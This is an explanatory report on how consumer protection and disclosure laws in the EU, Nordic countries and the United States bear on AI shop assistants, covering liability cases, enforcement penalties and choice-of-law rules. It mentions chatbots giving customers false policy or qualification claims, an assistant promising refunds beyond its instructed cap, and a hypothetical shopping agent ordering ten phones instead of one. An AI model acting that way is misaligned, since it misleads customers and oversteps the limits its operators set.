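# How an AI assistant should follow different countries' consumer protection and disclosure laws

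## Consumer law in the EU, the Nordic countries and the United States

Consumer law governs dealings between a business (the trader) and a person who buys for private purposes (the consumer). It covers what the trader must tell the consumer before a sale, how it may advertise, which contract terms it may impose and what it owes when a product is faulty. Many traders now use AI assistants, chat programs that run on large language models, to deal with customers, and the same assistant may serve buyers in several countries. Those countries differ on when the assistant must say that it is a machine, which refund rights it must report and how it may sell. An answer that is right for a customer in Berlin may therefore be wrong for one in Sacramento, and giving it there may break the law.

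### Why consumer law has mandatory rules

Ordinary contract law lets two parties agree on almost anything. Consumer law limits that freedom with mandatory consumer rules, which a contract cannot set aside to the consumer's disadvantage. For example, if the law gives a buyer the right to return a product, the buyer may return it even after ticking a box to accept shop terms that say "all sales final".

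The usual justification for consumer law is that consumers and businesses do not bargain as equals. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority, in its *Public consultation* reply on the EU's consumer policy, wrote that "consumers as humans are in a weaker position compared to businesses", especially online. According to Terryn and Martos Marquez in *AI and Consumer Protection*, the national laws that European countries adopted from the 1950s on often aimed to protect a weaker party, but EU law later took as its model a rational consumer who can choose well once she has the facts. EU law therefore relies mainly on making traders disclose information, and only secondarily on rules that dictate the content of the contract.

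Customers ask a shop's AI assistant what their rights are, so a wrong answer undermines the remedy EU law relies on most, which is giving consumers information. Terryn and Martos Marquez doubt that information can still protect consumers once traders use AI to personalise offers and steer choices, and they want further regulation.

### The European Union

The EU legislates on consumer matters mostly through directives. A directive sets a result that all 27 member states must achieve, and each state then writes it into its own law, a step called transposition. A customer in Berlin therefore relies on German law and a customer in Stockholm on Swedish law, even where both laws implement the same directive.

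The level of harmonisation determines how far the German and Swedish provisions may differ. Minimum harmonisation sets a floor, and each country may protect consumers better. Full (or "maximum") harmonisation sets one level for every country. Article 4 of the Consumer Rights Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2011/83/EU*, 2011) forbids member states to keep or introduce diverging provisions, "including more or less stringent" ones, unless the directive allows it. The Digital Content Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, 2019) has nearly the same clause. The EU's first binding consumer instruments, in the 1980s, mostly set floors, and the EU turned to full harmonisation from about 2000. Five directives matter most for an online shop.

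| Directive | What it governs | Level of harmonisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Contract Terms Directive (1993) | Standard terms that the trader drafts in advance | Minimum |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair conduct before, during and after a sale | Full, except for financial services and real estate |
| Consumer Rights Directive (2011) | Information before the contract; the right to withdraw from it | Full, with limited exceptions |
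| Digital Content Directive (2019) | Faulty digital content and digital services | Full, with some national choices |
| Sale of Goods Directive (2019) | Faulty goods, including goods with built-in software | Full, with some national choices, such as a longer period of seller liability |

Even under full harmonisation, national laws can differ where a directive gives member states options. The European Commission's *About the directive* page explains that, under the Consumer Rights Directive, member states must report to the Commission which options they have used. Directives also change, and two amendments to this one began to apply in 2026, one in June and one in September. Some fully harmonised rules are also worded very broadly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits conduct that falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's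 behaviour, and Terryn and Martos Marquez consider it uncertain how a court would apply such words to AI. Someone configuring an assistant can often use a fully harmonised rule as one instruction for the whole EU after checking for national options, but needs to check each country's law when a rule only sets a minimum.

The European Commission announced a proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies in every member state without transposition into national law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think this may reduce differences in interpretation. They also call the act's title a misnomer, because the act would also cover trade in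 physical shops.

The blog post *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes enforcement as the more important motive, because the Commission wants to pursue large cross-border cases itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and it can only enforce rules that apply directly. *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists a right to reach a human in customer service among the highlights, which would affect any shop that relies on a chatbot for support. None of this is law yet. Parliament and Council still have to take positions, and the act would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

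### The Nordic countries

Denmark, Finland and Sweden are EU members, and Norway and Iceland adopt much of EU consumer law without being members. In the 1970s, before the EU had binding consumer rules, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden each created a Consumer Ombudsman. Ombudsmen in many countries hear complaints about public bodies, but the Nordic consumer ombudsmen supervise businesses and check that their marketing complies with the law. Denmark's issues guidelines, carries out inspections and enforces the law through negotiation, orders or court proceedings, according to the Better Internet for Kids page on the *Danish Marketing Practices Act § 32 (2)*. Sweden's ombudsman now also heads the Swedish Consumer Agency, and Norway's supervisor is now the Norwegian Consumer Authority, Forbrukertilsynet.

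The core rule these authorities enforce is a general clause, which sets a short, open standard instead of listing offences. Norway's original clause, in the text that WIPO reproduces as *The Marketing Control Act* (1972), prohibited business conduct that was unreasonable toward consumers. In the later act, in Forbrukertilsynet's English version, *The Marketing Control Act*, section 6 closely follows the EU test for unfair commercial practices. Section 2 adds that marketing must not conflict with "good marketing practice", which depends on general ethical and moral views and on whether the marketing uses offensive means. Because the EU directive does not cover taste and decency, a sales message could pass the EU test and still breach section 2. Danish law equates "good commercial practice" with the EU's professional diligence, according to the English text from KFST, the country's competition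 and consumer authority.

An open standard is hard to turn into instructions for software because it provides no checklist, but the authorities like that openness. In a joint position, the Nordic Consumer Protection Authorities (2025) told the Commission that principle-based law gives them flexible, technology-neutral tools and that specific rules "are not always the best solution". Denmark endorsed only the part of the paper about enforcement, so this is the view of the other four. They made an exception for dark patterns, meaning interface or dialogue designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, and supported an outright ban. The Digital Fairness Act would introduce that ban and nearly twenty new, fairly specific obligations.

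The Nordic authorities also work closely together. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority mentions regular meetings and joint groups of case handlers in *Nordic Consumer Protection Authorities deepen their cooperation in strategic work*. The groups cover digital issues, price information and the protection of children, among other subjects. The Norwegian authority may therefore learn of a complaint made in Sweden about a trader's assistant.

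Norway and Iceland receive EU law through the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement that extends the EU's internal market to them and to Liechtenstein, all three of which belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). After the EU adopts an act, a joint committee of the EU and these three states decides to add it to the agreement. Consumer legislation goes into Annex XIX, according to EFTA's *Flanking horizontal policies*. If the act requires a change in national law, the national parliament must approve. Norway and Iceland must then write the act into their own legislation before it takes effect there. This applies to regulations as well as directives, according to EFTA's *European Economic Area*.

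EU consumer law takes time to reach Norway and Iceland. The EU adopted the Digital Content and Sale of Goods Directives in May 2019, and the EEA Joint Committee (2021) decided to add them to the EEA Agreement in February 2021. The EEA Joint Committee (2025) reported that at the end of November 2024 Norway had failed to transpose 1.2% of the directives due and Iceland 2.1%, both up from a year earlier. These shares are small, and a customer in Oslo usually has much the same rights as one in Stockholm. But their rights can differ on any given rule, and a model that treats Norway as an EU member will miss the difference. The Digital Fairness Act, if it passes, would apply directly in Sweden but would apply in Norway only after the committee and the Norwegian legislature had acted.

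### The United States

American consumer protection rests on a federal standard and the statutes of the fifty states. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal standard, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Act does not define deception. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) explains that under the FTC's policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to influence a choice about a product. The Act does limit what counts as unfair: the practice must cause or threaten substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

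Section 5 regulates traders' conduct and, unlike the Consumer Rights Directive, does not list rights that every buyer holds. It has developed mostly through enforcement actions, which bind only the parties. The FTC can also write binding rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive, but it has rarely used this power. For years it went straight to court to recover money from first-time violators, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in 2021. The FTC must now win an administrative order before it can seek money, unless the conduct breaks a specific rule or statute.

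Every US state has a statute that broadly prohibits deceptive practices, and many also prohibit unfair or unconscionable ones, according to *Unfair, Deceptive and Abusive Practices (UDAP)*, a page from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Most of these laws date from the 1960s onward and are modeled on the FTC Act. Many let customers sue traders, according to *Consumer Actions Against Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices*, whereas the federal act leaves enforcement to the FTC.

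State consumer protection laws vary in their wording. Arkansas gives eleven examples of forbidden practices. California's Unfair Competition Law does not mention the FTC Act, though a survey on the legal site Mondaq notes that California courts treat the FTC's interpretations as persuasive. California also has statutes on narrower subjects, including bots and automatic renewals. An assistant therefore usually needs to know which state's law applies to answer an American customer's question completely.

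### Three kinds of assistant

Consumers meet AI in at least three roles, and the law bears on each differently.

A shop's own AI agent acts on the shop's behalf, so the shop can meet or breach its duties to customers under consumer law through what the agent tells them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), gives handling customer queries, processing refunds and recommending products as typical uses.

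Someone with a broken phone may ask a general chatbot what the seller owes them, as they would a well-read friend. Neither the chatbot nor the company behind it took part in the sale, but the chatbot can still cite the wrong country's rules.

Some AI agents buy for the consumer instead of selling for a business. *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (Busch, 2025) described consumers as using chatbots mainly to generate images and answer questions. A year later, CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), the summary of an issue paper that Busch wrote for the think tank, cited estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. EU consumer law, however, assumes that the buyer is human. For instance, it requires the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that an order creates a duty to pay, and whether software can do that on a person's behalf is unresolved. Busch wants lawmakers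 to settle such points soon. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series in which Busch's paper appeared, though the think tank states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

The main subject here is the shop's own agent. The other two are included where they affect it. General chatbots are relevant because a shop's agent often runs on the same underlying model and can make the same mistakes about national law.

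### One shop, four customers

A single example will run through the sections that follow. A web shop sells a phone and a monthly cloud storage plan, and one assistant answers all its customers. Four of them live in Berlin, Stockholm, Oslo and Sacramento. Each has bought both products online for private use, and each asks the same four questions:

- Is this a person?
- Can I return the phone on day 10 because I changed my mind?
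- The phone failed after 30 months, so what am I owed?
- How do I cancel the cloud plan?

The question about a person concerns AI disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The day-10 question involves both the right of withdrawal and the shop's return policy, which assistants easily confuse. The right of withdrawal is a consumer's legal right to cancel a distance purchase within a set time without giving a reason, while the return policy is whatever the shop chooses to offer beyond the customer's legal rights. The failed phone falls under the legal guarantee, which makes the seller liable for faulty goods whatever the contract says. The question about cancelling the plan involves the contract, the law that governs it, and how much the assistant may try to persuade the customer to stay before accepting the cancellation.

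The shop influences the answers mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and uses along with it to write each reply. It might contain the product list, the return policy, the tone to adopt, a limit on the refunds that the assistant may grant and the cases that it must pass to a human. Customers normally never see it. The shop can write one prompt for everybody, or its software can insert a different passage for each country, using the delivery address on the order. If the prompt doesn't specify the country, the model has only the conversation to infer it from, which is unreliable because the customer in Berlin may well write in English. The model then uses a jurisdictional default, the country whose rules it applies when the user has named none.

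## Who is responsible for what the assistant says

Suppose the model assumes the wrong country and tells the customer in Berlin that she cannot return the phone on day 10 because the shop does not take back opened phones. A customer in Sacramento might have to accept that answer, but the customer in Berlin has a right of withdrawal. She believes the assistant and keeps the phone. Nobody at the shop decided to tell her this, and no employee saw the message.

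A court would first decide whether the message counts as the shop's own statement, and then whether it was false or misleading. A customer who lost money by relying on the answer may sue for damages. A consumer association or a public authority may act because the answer was likely to mislead people, even if nobody lost anything. If the assistant promised more than the shop's policy allows, such as a 60-day return period, the customer may argue that the promise binds the shop. The customer in Berlin also keeps her right of withdrawal whatever the assistant told her, because a mandatory consumer rule gives her that right, but she has to learn of it in time to use it.

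Traders have mostly disputed whether an assistant's statements count as their own. A Canadian airline and a German beauty clinic each lost after arguing that they do not.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day he looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to the page it linked to on the same website, the airline did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but did not receive it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used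 "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

Moffatt took the case to a small-claims body, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that doing so caused a loss.

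Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for it, as for any other page. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The correct rule appeared elsewhere on the site, but the airline could not explain why customers should trust that page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another.

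Moffatt had claimed C$880. An Air Canada employee had told him by telephone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. The tribunal accepted that figure but added the taxes and airport charges Moffatt would have paid anyway, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total the tribunal used.) With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

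The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a well-drafted contract clause could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced the text. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada did not explain, so the same reasoning would apply to an assistant that runs on a large language model.

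### The German judgments of 2026

The higher regional court in Hamm examined the technology in much more detail in May 2026, in a judgment that the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, although neither man has that qualification. In further answers it gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

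After a consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter, the company switched the chatbot off, then instructed it to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and added a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. Aesthetify refused to sign an undertaking not to repeat the statements, so the association sued under Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which implements the EU directive on unfair commercial practices.

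Aesthetify had a better argument than Air Canada. It said that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, with no human deciding on them, and that an outside firm had built and trained it using only the clinic's own texts. Those texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. Aesthetify added that nobody could establish whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards.

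The court held Aesthetify liable even though it accepted that no human had decided on any single answer. It treated the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers that the company sufficiently controlled. The court's evidence of control was that Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with one instruction and a filter. It compared the chatbot with a program that generates contracts from a user's entries, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the business running it. It acknowledged that the contract program used text blocks written by people, but thought this made no legal difference.

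Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The judges knew of no general experience that supported this. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and said the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore a weak defence for a trader, at least in Germany.

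The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a more lenient test based on what precautions a business could reasonably take. Patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the company should have prevented false answers before launch. The court based this partly on the strict standards that apply in health care, but a phone shop can foresee questions about returns just as easily. The judges did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

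The court prohibited the statements and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the point is not yet settled in Germany. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German decisions as a sign that courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots, meaning liable without fault. *Moffatt* was formally a negligence case, but the tribunal inferred the lack of care from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A trader whose assistant gives wrong answers would find that inference hard to rebut.

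Two other German courts have held companies liable for false statements by AI services offered to the general public. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich held Google liable for false statements about businesses in its AI-generated search overviews, which the court treated as Google's own content rather than as search results. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a similar ruling by a Hamburg court over a false claim by Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, that an association received government funding. Both cases protected the reputation of the organisations described, not a buyer who got bad advice. However, they show that German courts will hold the operator of a general AI service responsible for its output, which matters for someone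 who asks a general chatbot about a broken phone.

### The United States

DLA Piper found no comparable American decision as of June 2026, but disputes do arise. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* covers one involving a Utah homeowner, his failing air conditioner and his home warranty company's chatbot.

If the customer in Sacramento sues, a 2025 California law known as AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant can still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that somebody else was partly at fault. The law doesn't give the customer a new claim, so she still needs a ground for suing, such as a deceptive practice or a broken promise.

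*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from a Syracuse University law journal, applies agency law, the rules on when one person can bind another, to the broken promise. An agent's actual authority is what the business has allowed it to do. Apparent authority is what the business has led customers to believe the agent may do, and it can bind the business even when the agent exceeds its instructions. The shop's system prompt might cap refunds at $50, but the customer sees only the shop's logo and an assistant that presents itself as customer service. If the assistant promises her $200, the hidden cap will not help the shop much. An offer to sell the phone for one dollar is different, because no reasonable customer would believe it.

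Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) also proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The judges in Hamm and British Columbia held the deployer responsible without using agency law, by treating the chatbot as equipment or as part of a website. Their approach is simpler for false information because nobody has to establish what the chatbot was authorised to state. Agency law is more useful when the assistant makes a deal, because it provides a test for which promises are binding.

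### The British guidance and the trader's suppliers

In guidance published on 9 March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. None of the four customers lives in the UK, and the guidance is only the CMA's view of the law, but it closely fits the shop's situation and is consistent with the result in Hamm.

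The CMA expects a business to test the agent before launch, to have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and to correct its prompts or workflows quickly when it gets something wrong. The CMA considers speed most important when the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. The comparison with an employee is imperfect here, because a faulty instruction in a system prompt can affect every conversation until somebody changes it, whereas a badly trained employee misinforms only the customers he deals with.

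In one of the CMA's examples, an agent that processes refunds has to take account of both the customer's statutory rights and any longer return period in the shop's own terms. A business that buys its agent from a supplier may itself break the law if it never checks whether the supplier has prepared the agent to comply with consumer law.

Most shops buy their chatbots. One company develops the language model, another may build the chatbot on top of it, and the shop adds its product list and policies. The customer has a contract only with the shop and can normally ignore the other companies. The clinic Aesthetify got its chatbot from a consulting firm, and the court held the clinic responsible for that firm's work too, under a provision that makes businesses answer for their contractors.

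The shop can try to recover its loss from the supplier, but the outcome depends on their contract. The contract may contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses of the other party, or a cap on the supplier's liability that leaves most of the loss with the shop. Even with an indemnity, the shop will struggle to prove that its supplier broke the contract if nobody can tell whether the model, the chatbot software or the shop's instructions caused a wrong answer, as Aesthetify claimed. Stored conversations and dated copies of the system prompt would help. In California, the shop can also argue in the customer's lawsuit that the supplier was partly at fault.

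The EU's AI Act divides duties differently, between the provider of an AI system and its deployer. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI. A shop is usually a deployer, but a company that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name also counts as a provider. A shop that commissions a custom assistant may therefore have the provider's duties as well. None of this changes the shop's position as a trader. If its assistant gives the customer in Berlin advice based on American refund rules, the shop will have to answer for it, even if the model's provider complied fully with the AI Act.

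### Agents that buy for the consumer

Responsibility is harder to assign when the customer also uses an AI agent. Suppose the customer in Stockholm asks a shopping agent to buy one phone and it orders ten. If she were as strictly responsible for her software as the shop is for its own, she would owe the price of ten phones, subject to any right to return them.

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for legal reform, adopted model rules on this question in April 2025. The rules are not law, but legislators can borrow from them. They distinguish the contract under which a supplier provides the consumer with a digital assistant from the contract the consumer then makes with a business through the assistant (ELI, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025).

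Article 6 of the rules requires the supplier to build the assistant so that the consumer either confirms a transaction or has a chance to object to it, or else to let the consumer opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest, which could arise if a seller paid the supplier to favour its products, and with the supplier's duty to warn users about problematic trading partners. Under Article 22, the assistant's actions do not count as the consumer's own when the assistant departs from what could reasonably be expected. The order for ten phones would probably fall under this exception.

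That protects the customer in Stockholm but leaves the trader to bear the consequences. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, said at the ELI webinar that this may be unfair to traders, who neither chose nor controlled the assistant. She also doubted whether the rules treat assistants as tools, as ELI intends, since several provisions resemble the law of agency. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the legal certainty but thought some of the obligations were too rigid and a risk to innovation. The rules seem fair to a trader who could have noticed the error, as with a private buyer's order for ten phones. Tang's objection is stronger when the order looks ordinary, because the trader has no reason to query it.

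The European Law Institute is drafting standard contract terms for automated contracting, in a project due to run until March 2027, according to its page *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Until legislators act, a shop has to rely on general contract law when a customer's agent makes a mistake.

### Who enforces the rules, and what a breach can cost

The sum in *Moffatt* was small because one customer claimed one loss. Public enforcement is a larger risk, and its cost depends heavily on the country.

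| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | Competition and Markets Authority | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| EU consumer law, in coordinated cross-border action | National authorities | Set nationally, but at least 4% of annual turnover in the countries concerned |
| EU AI Act, duty of AI disclosure | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower) |
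| German court order against an unfair practice | Civil courts, often at the request of consumer associations | €250,000 for each further breach |
| Swedish Marketing Act | Consumer Ombudsman and courts | 4% of annual turnover |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | $53,088 per violation of an order or rule, the amount set in January 2025 |
| California Unfair Competition Law | State attorney general and local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |

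A cap per violation can rise with the number of chatbot conversations, unlike a cap set as a percentage of turnover. Suppose a shop has 60 employees and a worldwide turnover of €20 million, including €5 million from Germany and €3 million from Sweden. In a coordinated case about those two countries, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of €8 million, or €320,000. The maximum for failing to disclose the AI would be 3% of €20 million, or €600,000. If the shop also sold in the UK, the limit there would be €2 million. In California, which caps penalties per violation, the maximum would be $1.25 million if the assistant gave 500 customers the same wrong answer and a court counted each as a violation. A first mistake that the trader quickly corrects is unlikely to lead to a fine near these maximums.

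The AI Act sets a higher limit on fines, €35 million or 7% of turnover, for practices it prohibits outright, such as seriously harmful manipulation. It does not fine a shop merely because its assistant misstated the return period, which remains a matter for consumer law.

Within the EU, each country's authority normally handles breaches that affect its own consumers. When a practice affects several countries, the authorities can act together through the Consumer Protection Cooperation network, which also includes Norway and Iceland. A shop that uses the same assistant in every country is an obvious case for joint action, because one faulty instruction may mislead customers in Berlin, Stockholm and Oslo.

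The Nordic authorities have strong formal powers. Norway's authority once had to seek a voluntary settlement before it could take a case to a separate body, the Market Council. According to a Norwegian government consultation paper, the authority can now impose sanctions itself for any breach of the Marketing Control Act. It can impose an infringement fine for a breach that has already happened, or a coercive fine that a trader pays only if it disobeys an order. Forbrukerrådet (2026), Norway's publicly funded consumer council, explained the difference in a letter on the authority's mandate. The letter also cites a newspaper headline saying that hundreds are accused of breaking the law and almost none are punished. A trader in Oslo may therefore have a chance to correct its assistant before it pays anything.

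Customers in Sweden can also take a dispute to ARN, the national board for consumer disputes. Its decisions are recommendations, so the customer may still have to go to court if the shop refuses to comply.

In the United States, state attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away, while the FTC usually needs an administrative order first. A shop with customers in Sacramento may therefore face a more immediate threat from California's attorney general than from the FTC.

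The FTC's power to investigate is broader than its power to fine. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Later that month the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies.

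The FTC's subpoenas are based on the same ban on unfair or deceptive practices that applies to the shop, though they are not accusations and do not concern a shop's refund advice. The FTC is using the ban to examine how developers build and safeguard their models as well as how they advertise them. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could force changes to the design of its models. A shop's assistant that runs on one of those models could then start answering customers differently, even though the shop had changed nothing.

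## Which country's law applies to a customer

A shop that is responsible for its assistant's statements has to know which country's law those statements must comply with. Every legal system has rules for choosing which law applies when a dispute crosses a border. A court in Berlin uses EU rules, while courts in Oslo and Sacramento use Norwegian and California rules, so the result can depend on where the customer sues. But under all three sets of rules, someone who shops online from home usually gets at least some protection under the law of the place where she lives.

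### The EU rule

Courts in every EU country except Denmark follow the Rome I Regulation (the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008*, 2008). Under its general rules, the parties to a contract may choose the law that governs it. If they choose none, the law of the seller's country governs a sale of goods.

Under Article 6's separate rule for consumers, the law of the country where the consumer habitually lives governs the contract if the trader does business there or "by any means, directs such activities" to that country, and the contract falls within the scope of those activities. The trader's terms may choose another law, but the consumer keeps the protection of her home country's mandatory consumer rules.

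Suppose the shop is incorporated in Delaware and its terms specify Delaware law. The customer in Berlin still has her German right of withdrawal on day 10. Delaware law could govern a point that German law leaves to the parties, such as how to read the conditions of a loyalty discount. Lawyers disagree about which law should apply when the chosen law is more generous to the consumer. Some think a court should compare the two laws and apply whichever rule favours her, while others think it should apply her home law because she knows it best.

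Article 6 depends on where the consumer lived when she made the contract, not on her nationality. If the customer in Berlin moves to Oslo a month later, German law still governs her purchase. Rome I can also lead to the law of a country outside the EU, and it treats a territory with its own contract law as a separate country. A German judge hearing a claim by the customer in Sacramento would therefore look to Californian law, not to American law in general.

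### When a shop directs its business to a country

Rome I does not define "directs". The leading judgment on its meaning is *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof*, which the EU's Court of Justice delivered in December 2010 and which covers two cases. In one, Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, had booked a voyage on a German company's freighter and wanted his money back because the ship did not match its description on an agent's website. In the other, an Austrian hotel sued a German guest over a bill. Both disputes were about which country's courts could hear them, but the rule on courts uses the same concept of directing, and the preamble to Rome I calls for the same interpretation.

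The Court held that a trader's website directs business to a country only if the trader showed, before the contract, that it envisaged doing business with consumers there. It is not enough that people in that country can open the site, and whether they can order through it does not decide the matter. The Court listed signs that a trader envisaged such business, which national courts must weigh together and may add to.

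| What the trader does | Weight in *Pammer* |
|---|---|
| Names the consumer's country as one where it sells | Clear expression of intention |
| Pays a search engine to bring in consumers from that country | Clear expression of intention |
| Lets customers use a language or currency not generally used in its own country | Evidence |
| Uses a neutral domain such as .com, or another country's domain | Evidence |
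| Gives its telephone number with the international code | Evidence |
| Mentions customers from various countries, for example in reviews | Evidence |
| Gives an email or postal address | No evidence |

A shop that offers delivery to Sweden at checkout names Sweden as a place where it sells. This comes very close to a clear expression of intention, although the list does not include delivery as a separate item.

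The Court's treatment of language was surprising because the preamble to Rome I describes a site's language and currency as irrelevant, a tension that SCL's *Web Sites and Jurisdiction* noted. The Court resolved it by applying the preamble's statement only to the language and currency of the trader's own country. A German shop's use of German and euros is therefore not evidence that it wants Austrian customers, but also offering Swedish and kronor is some evidence that it wants Swedish ones.

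Two later judgments, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Electronic Commerce and Contractual Obligations* (2020), made the test easier for consumers to meet. In *Mühlleitner* (2012), the Court held that the parties need not have concluded the contract at a distance. In *Emrek* (2013), a German had bought a used car at a dealer's premises in France. The dealer's website gave a German mobile number, but the buyer had heard of the business from acquaintances, not through the website. The Court did not require a causal link between the website and the sale, although such a link would be further evidence that the test was met.

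### An assistant that answers in Norwegian

Suppose that a German shop has a website in German, charges euros and has never advertised in Norway. A customer in Oslo asks its assistant in Norwegian what the phone costs. She gets a fluent answer with a price in kroner. Does this help to show that the shop directs its business to Norway? *Pammer* is much older than assistants of this kind, so the answer has to be argued from the Court's reasoning. (The Court's rulings do not bind Norwegian judges on this point, but they work with the same concept.)

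Letting consumers use a foreign language or currency on a site is evidence that the business directs its activities to their country. This arguably applies to the chat window, which is part of the site and may let a customer discuss her whole purchase in Norwegian.

However, the Court wanted evidence that the trader intended to sell abroad. It reasoned that a trader who pays for advertising in another country shows this intention, whereas a website reaches every country at no extra cost, whether or not the trader wants it to. The ability to answer in Norwegian likewise comes with the language model, and the shop may not even know about it. On this view, an answer in Norwegian shows little more than that people in Norway can open the website.

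The second argument seems stronger if the language is the only evidence. A price in kroner suggests that the shop intended to sell in that currency if the shop set the price itself and accepts payment in kroner, but not if the model merely converted a euro price. An instruction in the system prompt to answer customers in their own language would also suggest intention, as would the shop's decision to leave the assistant unchanged after reading a hundred conversations with people in Norway.

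The assistant's statements about delivery could matter more than the language it uses. If it tells a customer "Yes, we deliver to Oslo" before she orders, it has named a place in Norway where the shop sells. A court that treats the assistant's statements as the shop's own, as the court in Hamm did, would probably count this against the shop.

A shop that already lists Norway at its checkout gains little by disputing whether Norwegian law applies to customers there. If a shop wants to sell only in Germany, its assistant can tell customers so in whatever language they write, and the shop can refuse orders from elsewhere.

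### Clauses that hide the customer's home protection

Amazon's European sales company, based in Luxembourg, sold to Austrian consumers through its German-language site. Under its standard terms, Luxembourg law applied. An Austrian consumer association, Verein für Konsumenteninformation (VKI), asked the Austrian courts to prohibit that term and several others, and the case reached the Court of Justice as *VKI v. Amazon* in 2016.

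A trader may choose its own country's law in its standard terms, and that choice alone does not make the clause unfair. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a clause is unfair if it gives consumers the impression that only the chosen law applies, without telling them that they keep the mandatory protection of their home law. Amazon had already changed its terms by the day of the judgment, according to Agence Europe's *Amazon concedes and changes general terms of sale* (2016). The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had given an unfavourable opinion less than two months before the judgment.

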